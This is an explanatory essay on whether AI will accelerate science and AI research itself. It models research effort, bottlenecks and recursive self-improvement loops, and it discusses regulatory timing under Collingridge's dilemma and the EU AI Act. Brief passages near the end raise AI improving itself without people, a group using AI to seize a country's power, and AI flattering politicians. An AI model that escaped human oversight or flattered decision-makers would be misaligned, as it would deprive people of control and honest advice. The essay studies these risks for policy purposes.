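Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier, according to *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The study used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. AI probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because ambitious scientists with well-funded laboratories may be quicker to adopt it.

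The same study found that research using AI covered a range of topics about 4.6 percent narrower, and that scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less. One likely reason is that AI works best where data are already plentiful, so scientists who use it gather there. The resulting duplication would lower λ in the growth law.

The narrowing could also make future predictions worse. Agrawal and colleagues point out that testing an unlikely candidate in a little-studied area can be worthwhile because the result improves later predictions. But a scientist who needs a publication this year has more reason to test the most likely candidate. Science as a whole can therefore explore too little even when each scientist chooses sensibly. Still, a narrowing of 4.6 percent is small, and the larger output may well outweigh it.

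### From a molecule to a medicine

Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who says AI could perhaps cut the time it takes to design a drug from an average of ten years to months or even weeks. But ten years is roughly how long it takes to develop a drug from start to finish, and much of that time goes into testing in people.

Rentosertib is a drug meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes it increasingly hard to breathe. To develop it, the company Insilico Medicine used AI first to choose a protein to block and then to propose molecules that might block it. Going from choosing the protein to naming a drug candidate took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024). Insilico says this usually takes two and a half to four years. Its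 chemists still had to make and test molecules in a laboratory, though fewer than 80.

| Stage | Approximate dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the protein and designing the molecule | Mid-2019 to early 2021 | 18 months |
| Preparing for the first human dose | To late 2021 | 9 months |
| Safety trials in healthy volunteers | To early 2023 | 14 months |
| First trial in patients | To late 2024 | 20 months |

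*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial in patients, which mainly tested safety. The trial lasted 12 weeks for each of its 71 participants, but recruiting them and analysing the results took much longer. On average, the 18 people on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the 17 who took a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. With such small groups, the true benefit could be much larger or smaller, so Xu and colleagues recommend larger and longer trials.

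AI therefore seems to have saved at least a year on the first stage, although one project without a comparison isn't enough to establish how much. The other stages took more than three years, and the drug still wasn't ready for use. At that stage, an older medicine for the same disease, nintedanib, needed two more trials with 1,066 patients. The trials began in 2011, and American regulators approved nintedanib in 2014. Much of that time was unavoidable, because the trials measured how each patient's breathing changed over 52 weeks.

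## Could AI bring decades of technological progress within a few years?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that if AI did most of the world's research, it would probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade, meaning as much progress as the world would make in a hundred years at its recent pace. If the developments of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929.

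Their argument has three premises:

- AI will become able to do almost all the thinking that research requires, until AI systems together match the world's human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades and could happen well within one.
- Total research effort will then grow far faster than the human research workforce does.
- This growth will outweigh the fall in research productivity.

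### Why AI research effort could grow so fast

Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that companies can run 25 times as many copies of an equally capable AI model every year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year and the computing power available for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

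They describe this as about 600 times faster than human growth, because 2,400 percent is 600 times 4 percent. On the logarithmic scale that growth models use, the ratio is about 80.

Growth like this can go almost unnoticed at first. Suppose, for illustration, that human researchers contribute 100 units of effort and AI contributes 1. A year later the figures are 104 and 25, and after two years they are 108 and 625. Total effort rises by about a quarter in the first year and more than fivefold in the second. Adding the two together assumes that an hour of AI research can replace an hour of human research, which is the first premise.

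MacAskill and Moorhouse don't assume that the trends continue unchanged. In their conservative scenario, a lack of electricity has stopped companies from training larger models by the time AI matches human researchers. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In their aggressive scenario it keeps growing 25-fold a year. (Later in the paper they give the conservative figure as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match their own table, but the argument works with either number.)

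### How much research a century of progress takes

They calculate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade to produce a century of progress. The growth law from earlier gives a way to check this. If λ is 1, the level that technology reaches depends only on the total amount of research done so far. A century in which effort grows by 4 percent a year adds up to

$$\int_0^{100} e^{0.04t}\,dt = \frac{e^{4}-1}{0.04} \approx 1{,}340$$

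times the current year's effort. To fit the same total into ten years, effort has to nearly double every year and end up about 900 times as large. That is close enough to 600, given how rough the inputs are. The conservative scenario supplies about 6 million times the current year's effort, which would otherwise take about 310 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise get just over three hundred.

Falling research productivity doesn't change this result, because ideas would also get harder to find during an ordinary century of research. The feedback exponent φ therefore drops out of the comparison. Duplicated work matters more. If λ is 0.5, effort has to grow about 27,000-fold, and the conservative scenario brings about 220 years of progress instead of 310.

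The third premise is therefore much safer than it looks if research effort grows ten million-fold. But American research effort has grown only 23-fold since the 1930s, so nobody knows whether λ would stay the same over a much larger increase. The calculation also assumes that research consists only of thinking, with no waiting for experiments.

### When AI improves AI

AI could also speed up its own development. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show why it might not follow.

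In their model, researchers find better algorithms, so a company gets a more capable AI from the same computing power. That AI then helps to find the next improvement. The outcome depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. If a 10 percent gain leads to another 6 percent, then 3.6 percent, and so on, the gains shrink toward zero and add up to 25 percent. If 10 percent leads to 11 percent and then to 12.1 percent, the process sustains itself even if the company never adds another researcher or chip.

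Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of this loop by multiplying three numbers:

$$\text{loop strength} = r \cdot e \cdot k$$

- *r* is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1.
- *e* is the proportional increase in research effort when AI becomes one point more capable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models.
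- *k* is the number of points that AI gains when algorithmic efficiency rises 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). It is about 6.5.

The loop sustains itself if its strength is above 1, which requires each extra point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much faster engineers work with AI to estimate that each point has raised effort by about 9 percent since coding agents arrived. That gives a loop strength of about 0.6, which is below the threshold, although they think it has been rising.

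The estimate could easily be wrong. The paper lists other estimates of how fast algorithms improve. With the same growth in research effort, an estimate of tenfold a year would put the threshold at only about 7 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself, while an estimate of 2.5-fold a year would put it at about 18 percent. The 9 percent figure is also weak because it depends on engineers judging their own productivity. In METR (2026), a note on an earlier version of the paper, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

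A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. With a strength of 0.6, it would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop, if companies kept adding people and computing power at the same rate as before.

The loop could also weaken. Some algorithms are already close to their limit. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. AI might also improve much more at tasks with a clear score, such as making code run faster, than at the rest of research. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and it might do little for medicine or energy.

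MacAskill and Moorhouse gave the loop a roughly even chance of sustaining itself, but their conservative scenario doesn't include it. Evidence that the loop is too weak to sustain itself would therefore make their aggressive scenario less likely, but it wouldn't refute their argument.

### What has happened inside the AI companies

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In a public document in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

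METR staff then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Their main result was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause this. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant.

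METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up invention in at least one field. But it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the details could help other companies go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

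METR acknowledges that the scores may also exaggerate the real improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the period used for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the acceleration is only 1.4-fold when METR includes models from all developers.

On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones, so the announcement is partly a forecast. Even a real doubling wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself, since a loop with a strength of 0.6 could produce one.

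OpenAI reported that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For tasks that take four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The agents completed 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, but 25 percent of those to write code for running models.

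AI agents have contributed less to the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long, while others complained that agents lack "research taste", the judgment to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

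In the "NanoGPT speedrun", volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models the already optimised program from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each, and that they made only small improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples. If it can reach only the low branches, it saves a lot of work at first and much less once those branches are bare.

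*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of published research, concludes that AI systems can keep useful changes to themselves and sometimes get better at making them. It finds no proof that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

### Steps that AI can't speed up

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. Even if each employee were right, the company as a whole could be only twice as fast.

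If AI speeds up a share *p* of the time that a project takes by a factor of *k*, and doesn't affect the rest, then

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the overall speedup when only part of a project gets faster. If AI makes 90 percent of a project 100 times as fast, the whole project runs about 9 times as fast. If AI can speed up only half, the project runs about twice as fast, and speeding up that half further would barely help. For the project to run 10 times as fast, the steps AI can't speed up must take less than a tenth of the original time. At Anthropic, making 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast would double the overall speed.

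**Software.** Suppose, for illustration, that a team spends 60 percent of its time writing code and 40 percent deciding what to build, reviewing the code and trying it out with users. If coding becomes 100 times as fast, the team finishes about 2.5 times as fast. Most of the remaining work is judgment, and a more capable AI could take over much of that too, so software is one of the most likely places for a tenfold gain. AI research is a partial exception, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs.

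**Drugs.** Rentosertib took about 61 months from the start of the project to the end of its first trial in patients. If its final trials and approval take three years, as they did for nintedanib, the total will be about 97 months. Designing the molecule took 18 of those months, so designing it instantly would make the whole project only about 1.2 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require finishing everything in less than ten months, but nintedanib's final trials alone followed each patient for a year.

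AI could still bring more drugs, even if each one takes as long as before. Roughly nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from one in ten to five in ten, the same number of candidates would yield five times as many drugs.

Builders started work on the third reactor at the Vogtle nuclear power station in Georgia in 2013, and it entered commercial operation in 2023. American regulators had first certified the design in 2006, so designing it faster wouldn't have shortened those ten years. A design that was easier to build might have. Solar panels avoid much of this delay because factories make them and crews can install them in a fraction of the time. Countries still took decades to adopt solar power, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is mainly about how fast people invent technologies rather than adopt them.

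### How much thinking can replace experiments

Economists have built the same idea into models of growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones divide work into tasks that can't easily replace one another. As machines take over some tasks, those become cheap, and the tasks left to people make up more of the total cost. Growth is then limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve. If machines could do every task in research, this limit would disappear, and growth might explode. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the outcome in that case would depend on whether self-improvement outweighs diminishing returns.

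In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti measured how automation had contributed to past American growth and used the results to project future growth. In their model, growth accelerates slowly. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060. Fast-improving machines eventually do most tasks, but the tasks left to people are what economists call "weak links", which hold back total output.

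MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical work by supposing that a century of progress would take 10,000 times as much thinking instead of 1,000 times. But if thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, there may be no amount that is enough. To see how much depends on this, suppose research effort combines thinking and physical work with equal weight, using the same formula as for AI and human programmers earlier. Thinking grows fivefold a year, as in the conservative scenario, and physical work grows 4 percent a year. With λ = 1, ten years then bring the following amounts of progress:

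| Elasticity of substitution | Most that extra thinking alone can raise research effort | Progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26-fold | 12 years' worth |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 17 years' worth |
| 0.9 | 512-fold | 75 years' worth |
| 1 | No limit | 131 years' worth |
| Research needs no physical work | No limit | 310 years' worth |

(The equal weights are only an illustration. An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same limit as Amdahl's law when AI can speed up half the work.)

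The same ten million-fold increase in thinking can bring several centuries of progress or hardly any extra. The elasticity of 0.25 for programmers and AI describes only one kind of work in one period. One study tried to estimate how well researchers can replace computing power for experiments in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its findings as inconclusive. They suggest that companies could find out by giving teams random amounts of staff and computing power, or more cheaply by asking managers how much progress they would make with twice as much of either.

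### Ways around the slow step

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect bottlenecks to slow progress but still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. One of their reasons is that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could offset a lack of progress in medicine. For example, if half of all fields made 190 years of progress in a decade and the other half made 10, the average would be 100. But people can't use better mathematics in place of a cure or a power station, so under the weak-link models this would be much less than a century of progress.

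They also expect AI to get more out of each experiment. When an experiment costs far more than AI reasoning, it makes sense to use a lot of reasoning to choose the right experiment and analyse the results. Simulations can also replace some experiments. This is a good reply where scientists already have the data to make accurate predictions, as they did for protein structures. It is weaker for questions such as a drug's long-term side effects, which nobody can yet predict reliably from a simulation.

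*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that laboratories can accelerate progress by running many experiments at the same time, even while each improvement takes more work. Parallel work helps less when one technology builds on another. Suppose five inventions each need three years of physical testing, and none can be tested until the one before it works. The fifth then takes at least 15 years, however many laboratories there are. So even when each technology makes the next one easier to invent, the need to develop them in order can still set a minimum time for the whole chain.

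Robots could do more of the physical work. If robots and laboratories nearly doubled in number every year, a decade could bring a century of progress even with a low elasticity, because physical work would no longer lag so far behind. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they expected rapid improvement. The total stock of AI computing power has grown even faster than this, doubling every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review. AI research runs its experiments on chips, so physical work should limit it less than it limits drug research, as long as companies can keep buying more chips and finding the electricity to run them.

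Sometimes people can redesign the slow step itself. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, although vaccines had usually taken many years. Companies overlapped the stages of testing and made doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The virus was also spreading so widely that the trials soon recorded enough infections to compare the groups. Trials for a slow disease such as pulmonary fibrosis can't produce results as quickly unless scientists find an early sign that reliably predicts how patients will do.

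### Where the forecasts disagree

Some forecasters expect AI to take over its own development very soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that, by a naive extrapolation of METR's results, AI might be less than a year from improving itself without people. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic head Dario Amodei argued in an essay of November 30, 2026, that AI might soon be able to build its own successor, though it can't yet. Such statements also attract investors, and Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the essay.

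By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years. He counted the tasks AI could make cheaper and didn't expect large effects from new scientific discoveries within that time.

| Forecast | Target date | What it predicts | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
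| thezvi | 2027 | AI might improve itself without people | AI capability |
| OpenAI's goal | March 2028 | An AI that can advance AI research | AI capability |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | By about 2045 | AI matches human research effort | AI capability |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | The following decade | A century of technological progress | Bottlenecks |
| Acemoglu | 2034 | Productivity at most 0.7% higher | Both |
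| Jones and Tonetti | 2040 and 2060 | Output 4% and 19% higher | Mainly bottlenecks |

These forecasts predict different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. AI could design its own successors in 2028, and the time needed for trials and construction could still keep economic output close to Jones and Tonetti's projected path for years afterwards.

Researchers who disagree about capability mostly disagree about whether AI will acquire research taste and whether the loop will become strong enough to sustain itself. New models and better data from the companies could settle much of this within a few years. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks to further AI progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion.

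Two people who both expect AI to match every human researcher by 2030 can still disagree about bottlenecks, and so about whether the next decade will bring 17 years of progress or 130. Better benchmark scores won't show who is right. The two would have to see whether laboratories with far more AI finish whole projects sooner, including the experiments, and whether later projects that depend on those can then start sooner.

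## Would faster progress change when governance decisions have to be made?

Governments usually regulate a technology after people have started using it and some have been harmed. This works if there is enough time between the first clear evidence of harm and when the technology becomes too hard to change. Faster progress could shorten that time. How much depends on whether invention, adoption, or both speed up.

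### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they know too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes his best-known sentence, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

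In 1908 American lawmakers could easily have set rules for the design of cars, but nobody could have warned them that cars would cause smog. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog in Los Angeles to exhaust fumes only in the 1950s, when Americans already owned tens of millions of cars. Lawmakers later acted, and from 1975 most new American cars had a catalytic converter, which removes much of the pollution from exhaust. The suburbs built around the car were much harder to change. Some effects of a technology can therefore still be easy to correct after others have become hard to change.

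According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge expected mistakes and, rather than calling for better forecasts, wanted society to choose technologies whose mistakes it could correct quickly and cheaply. He called the cost of correcting a wrong decision the "control cost". It tends to be high for projects that take long to build, come in large units and need specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations. An electricity grid with many small generators can more easily drop a bad design, but gives up economies of scale.

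A company that runs an AI model in its own data centres can change it overnight for every user, which is far cheaper than recalling cars. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can withdraw it.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) reviews about 40 years of regulation and argues that the dilemma is real but less disabling than it sounds. Regulators do well when a new technology harms people in a familiar way, such as by burning fuel, because they can predict the harm without fully understanding the technology. They have also done well with civil aviation, where expert organisations build precautions into equipment and routines. They struggle when scientists discover a new kind of harm, as with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, or when the harm depends on what people choose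 to do with a versatile tool. Parson lists AI among the technologies defined so loosely that a rule can easily cover the wrong things.

Even the successes often came late. Regulators let manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before requiring cleaner ones. Parson points out that catching up this way works only if the damage isn't sudden or irreversible.

### How much time is there?

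Suppose that ten years pass between clear evidence of a harm and entrenchment, and that a rule takes five years from the first proposal until it applies. Lawmakers can wait for the evidence and still have five years to spare. If progress is four times as fast and the rule still takes five years, the gap shrinks to two and a half years, so work on the rule has to start two and a half years before the evidence. In general, if the gap is *W* years at the old pace, progress is *k* times as fast and the rule takes *R* years, then

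$$\text{time to spare} = \frac{W}{k} - R$$

With these numbers, lawmakers have no time to spare at twice the old pace, and at ten times the pace they have to start four years before the evidence arrives.

This treats progress as a single speed, but invention and adoption can accelerate separately. In the next table, people would first use the technology in 20 years at the old pace. Clear evidence of harm would appear five years later, and entrenchment would follow after another ten. The rule always takes five years. (All these numbers are only an illustration.)

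| What becomes four times as fast | First use | Clear evidence | Entrenchment | Latest start for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 20 | Year 25 | Year 35 | 5 years after the evidence |
| Invention | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | 5 years after the evidence |
| Adoption | Year 20 | Year 21.25 | Year 23.75 | 2.5 years before the evidence |
| Adoption, but the harm takes as long as before to appear | Year 20 | Year 25 | Year 23.75 | 6.25 years before the evidence |
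| Invention and adoption | Year 5 | Year 6.25 | Year 8.75 | 2.5 years before the evidence |

Faster invention brings every date forward but doesn't change the time between a technology's first use and its entrenchment, so lawmakers face the problem sooner but can still wait for evidence. Faster adoption shortens that time. It may also bring the evidence sooner, because problems come to light faster when more people use a product, but not if the harm is a disease that takes years to develop. In that case, the technology is entrenched before anyone knows about the harm, and lawmakers would have to start work before its first use.

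If several technologies arrive at once, each rule may take longer because the same lawmakers and experts have to work on all of them. Suppose a parliament can finish only one such rule every five years, and evidence of harm from four technologies appears at the same time. The rules then apply after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years. If each rule is needed within ten years of the evidence, the third comes five years late and the fourth ten years late, even though each technology spreads no faster than before.

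A shorter gap also makes Collingridge's remedy harder to use. If it takes two years to try a rule, see what it does and revise it, a ten-year gap allows five attempts, but a gap of two and a half years allows only one.

So far, AI has sped up invention in a few fields more clearly than it has sped up adoption. This suggests that lawmakers will often have to deal with new technologies sooner, but can still learn from the first users. The exception is a technology that a single person could use to cause a catastrophe, such as a cheap method for making a dangerous virus. That person could do the damage even if no one else adopted the technology, so faster invention alone could cause lawmakers to act too late.

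### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It focused on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Companies offering AI for these uses would have to assess its risks, keep records and make sure people could oversee it. A law organised by use is hard to apply to a model that people can use for almost anything.

Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source* traces the AI Act's first provisions on general-purpose AI to late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A year later, just after ChatGPT's launch, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes the postponement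 partly to pressure from large technology companies. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* describes the position Parliament adopted in June 2023, which had separate layers of rules for general-purpose AI. Negotiators agreed on the final law that December.

The later dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Date | What happened or is due | Time since the proposal |
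|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | 3 years 9 months |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of these duties and bans begins | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply | 7 years 3 months |

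The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. Lawmakers postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, partly because the standards that tell companies how to comply weren't ready. Member states were also late in naming the authorities that would supervise companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Passing a law early therefore may not prevent delays, because someone still has to work out the details before it can apply.

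For hiring software, *R* is now more than six and a half years. If ten years were the right gap, that would be fast enough only while progress stayed below about one and a half times the old pace. The EU needed less time for general-purpose models because it added them to a law it was already negotiating. The duties on providers of these models took effect two years and eight months after ChatGPT's launch, but the Commission could not fine providers until a year later, long after ChatGPT had spread around the world.

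Delaying rules also means that more existing systems may be exempt from them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant duties took effect only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities follow a separate rule. Postponing the duties for hiring software by 16 months therefore gives companies that much longer to sell systems that may never have to comply.

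Observers draw opposite lessons from this history. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* regards the change of course during the negotiations as an achievement, but says only enforcement can show whether the change was enough. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus gave more time but didn't fix this. If Raposo is right, the early proposal committed Europe to a mistake that a later one might have avoided.

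The EU can also act much faster. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in about nine months, and it included a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, a little over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The harm was obvious, and lawmakers were adding the ban to an existing law.

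Finding out whether a rule works can take longer than passing it. In its first review, in May 2026, the Commission said it was still too early to assess the original bans, which had applied for more than a year.

### The 20th century at ten times the speed

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse speed up the 20th century tenfold to show what a century of progress in a decade would mean for decision-makers. In their version, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the project to build one. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real discussions, later wrote that if the group had needed to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

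If people also thought and acted ten times as fast, nothing important would change. The difficulty arises when technology speeds up and everything else keeps its current pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Official procedures also don't speed up by themselves. In late 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. If progress were ten times faster, a one-month wait would mean losing as much progress as a ten-month wait does now.

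The thought experiment makes the problem easy to imagine, but it isn't evidence that decisions would go wrong. In it, wars, elections and the founding of new states also speed up, which faster research wouldn't necessarily cause. If bottlenecks held back the technologies that most affect governments, such as weapons and power stations, much of the pressure would disappear.

### Which decisions can wait for better AI?

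If AI becomes much more capable, people could postpone some hard decisions until it can help. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for many problems. Spending heavily to search for drug candidates by hand, for example, makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better. But they suggest several tests for when waiting is a mistake.

One consideration is whether a problem will arrive before the AI that could solve it. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A later, wiser AI couldn't easily restore the balance of power, because the group would control that AI.

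When governance decisions have to be made also depends on whether the opportunity to act will close. Governments are now setting precedents on autonomous weapons, and early precedents can last a long time. The last major international agreement on outer space, for example, has stayed in place almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Some steps, such as negotiating a treaty, training officials or waiting for the next election, also take years however good the advice is.

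Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each thought they might end up with all the power that advanced AI could bring. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of it to a 20 percent chance of all of it, so both could gain by promising in advance to share. Once one side had won, it would no longer have a reason to promise this. Such an agreement would need some way to enforce the promise afterwards, which is the hardest part.

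The remaining test is whether early work would change the help that governments later get from advanced AI. Officials could make sure they are allowed to use it when it arrives, and developers could decide whether it should flatter politicians or challenge them.

These tests are useful even to someone who doubts that AI will ever be able to settle such questions. If the doubt is right, there is no point in delaying any decision until AI can help, but it still matters which opportunities will close. However, judging that an opportunity is about to close is a forecast, so Collingridge's dilemma applies to it too.

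### Early rules and rules with a trigger

The simplest response is to regulate before the harm is clear. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach argues that it is better to manage a technology "upstream", while people are still developing it, than to add rules after it is entrenched or something has gone badly wrong. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes this argument in order to criticise it.

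Biologists did this in the 1970s, soon after learning to join DNA from different organisms. They paused some experiments, assessed the dangers and resumed under stricter laboratory rules. It helped that the research community was small and that public agencies paid for much of the work. Parson counts this as a success but concedes that it may have been luck, since nobody could be sure how dangerous the experiments were. Early control is harder once the tools are cheap and widespread. By 2016, hobbyists could buy basic gene-editing kits for about $200.

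A rule made early can outlive the conditions it was written for. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam-driven road vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead of them. Parliament didn't exempt light motor vehicles until 1896. It isn't clear how much this held back British car makers, but the rule made no sense for cars. Lawmakers can also define a technology so clumsily that researchers work around the definition, as Parson says happened with attempts to ban cloning.

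Parson therefore recommends that early rules be easy to tighten, loosen or redirect, and that technical agencies have more power to change them. He admits this would move decisions away from elected politicians and give companies less certainty. A law can also include an expiry date so that mistakes end automatically, though useful protections could lapse too.

Lawmakers can avoid some of the guesswork with a trigger, a rule written in advance that applies only when AI reaches a certain level. Nobody has to comply if AI progress stalls, and if it continues, most of the slow work is already done. If the gap is two and a half years and the prepared rule takes one year to put into effect, officials would have a year and a half to spare instead of being two and a half years late.

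But someone has to measure the level. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a company can train an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the calculations and stay below the threshold, unless the Commission lowers it.

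Measuring abilities directly is harder. Anthropic's threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress was a trigger based on abilities, but the company itself judged when the threshold had been met. A legal trigger would need outside evaluators with access to the company's evidence.

European lawmakers considered and rejected another kind of trigger. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start a set period after it confirmed that the technical standards were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and the Parliament preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the duties then start even if no one is ready.

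### Slower adoption while people learn

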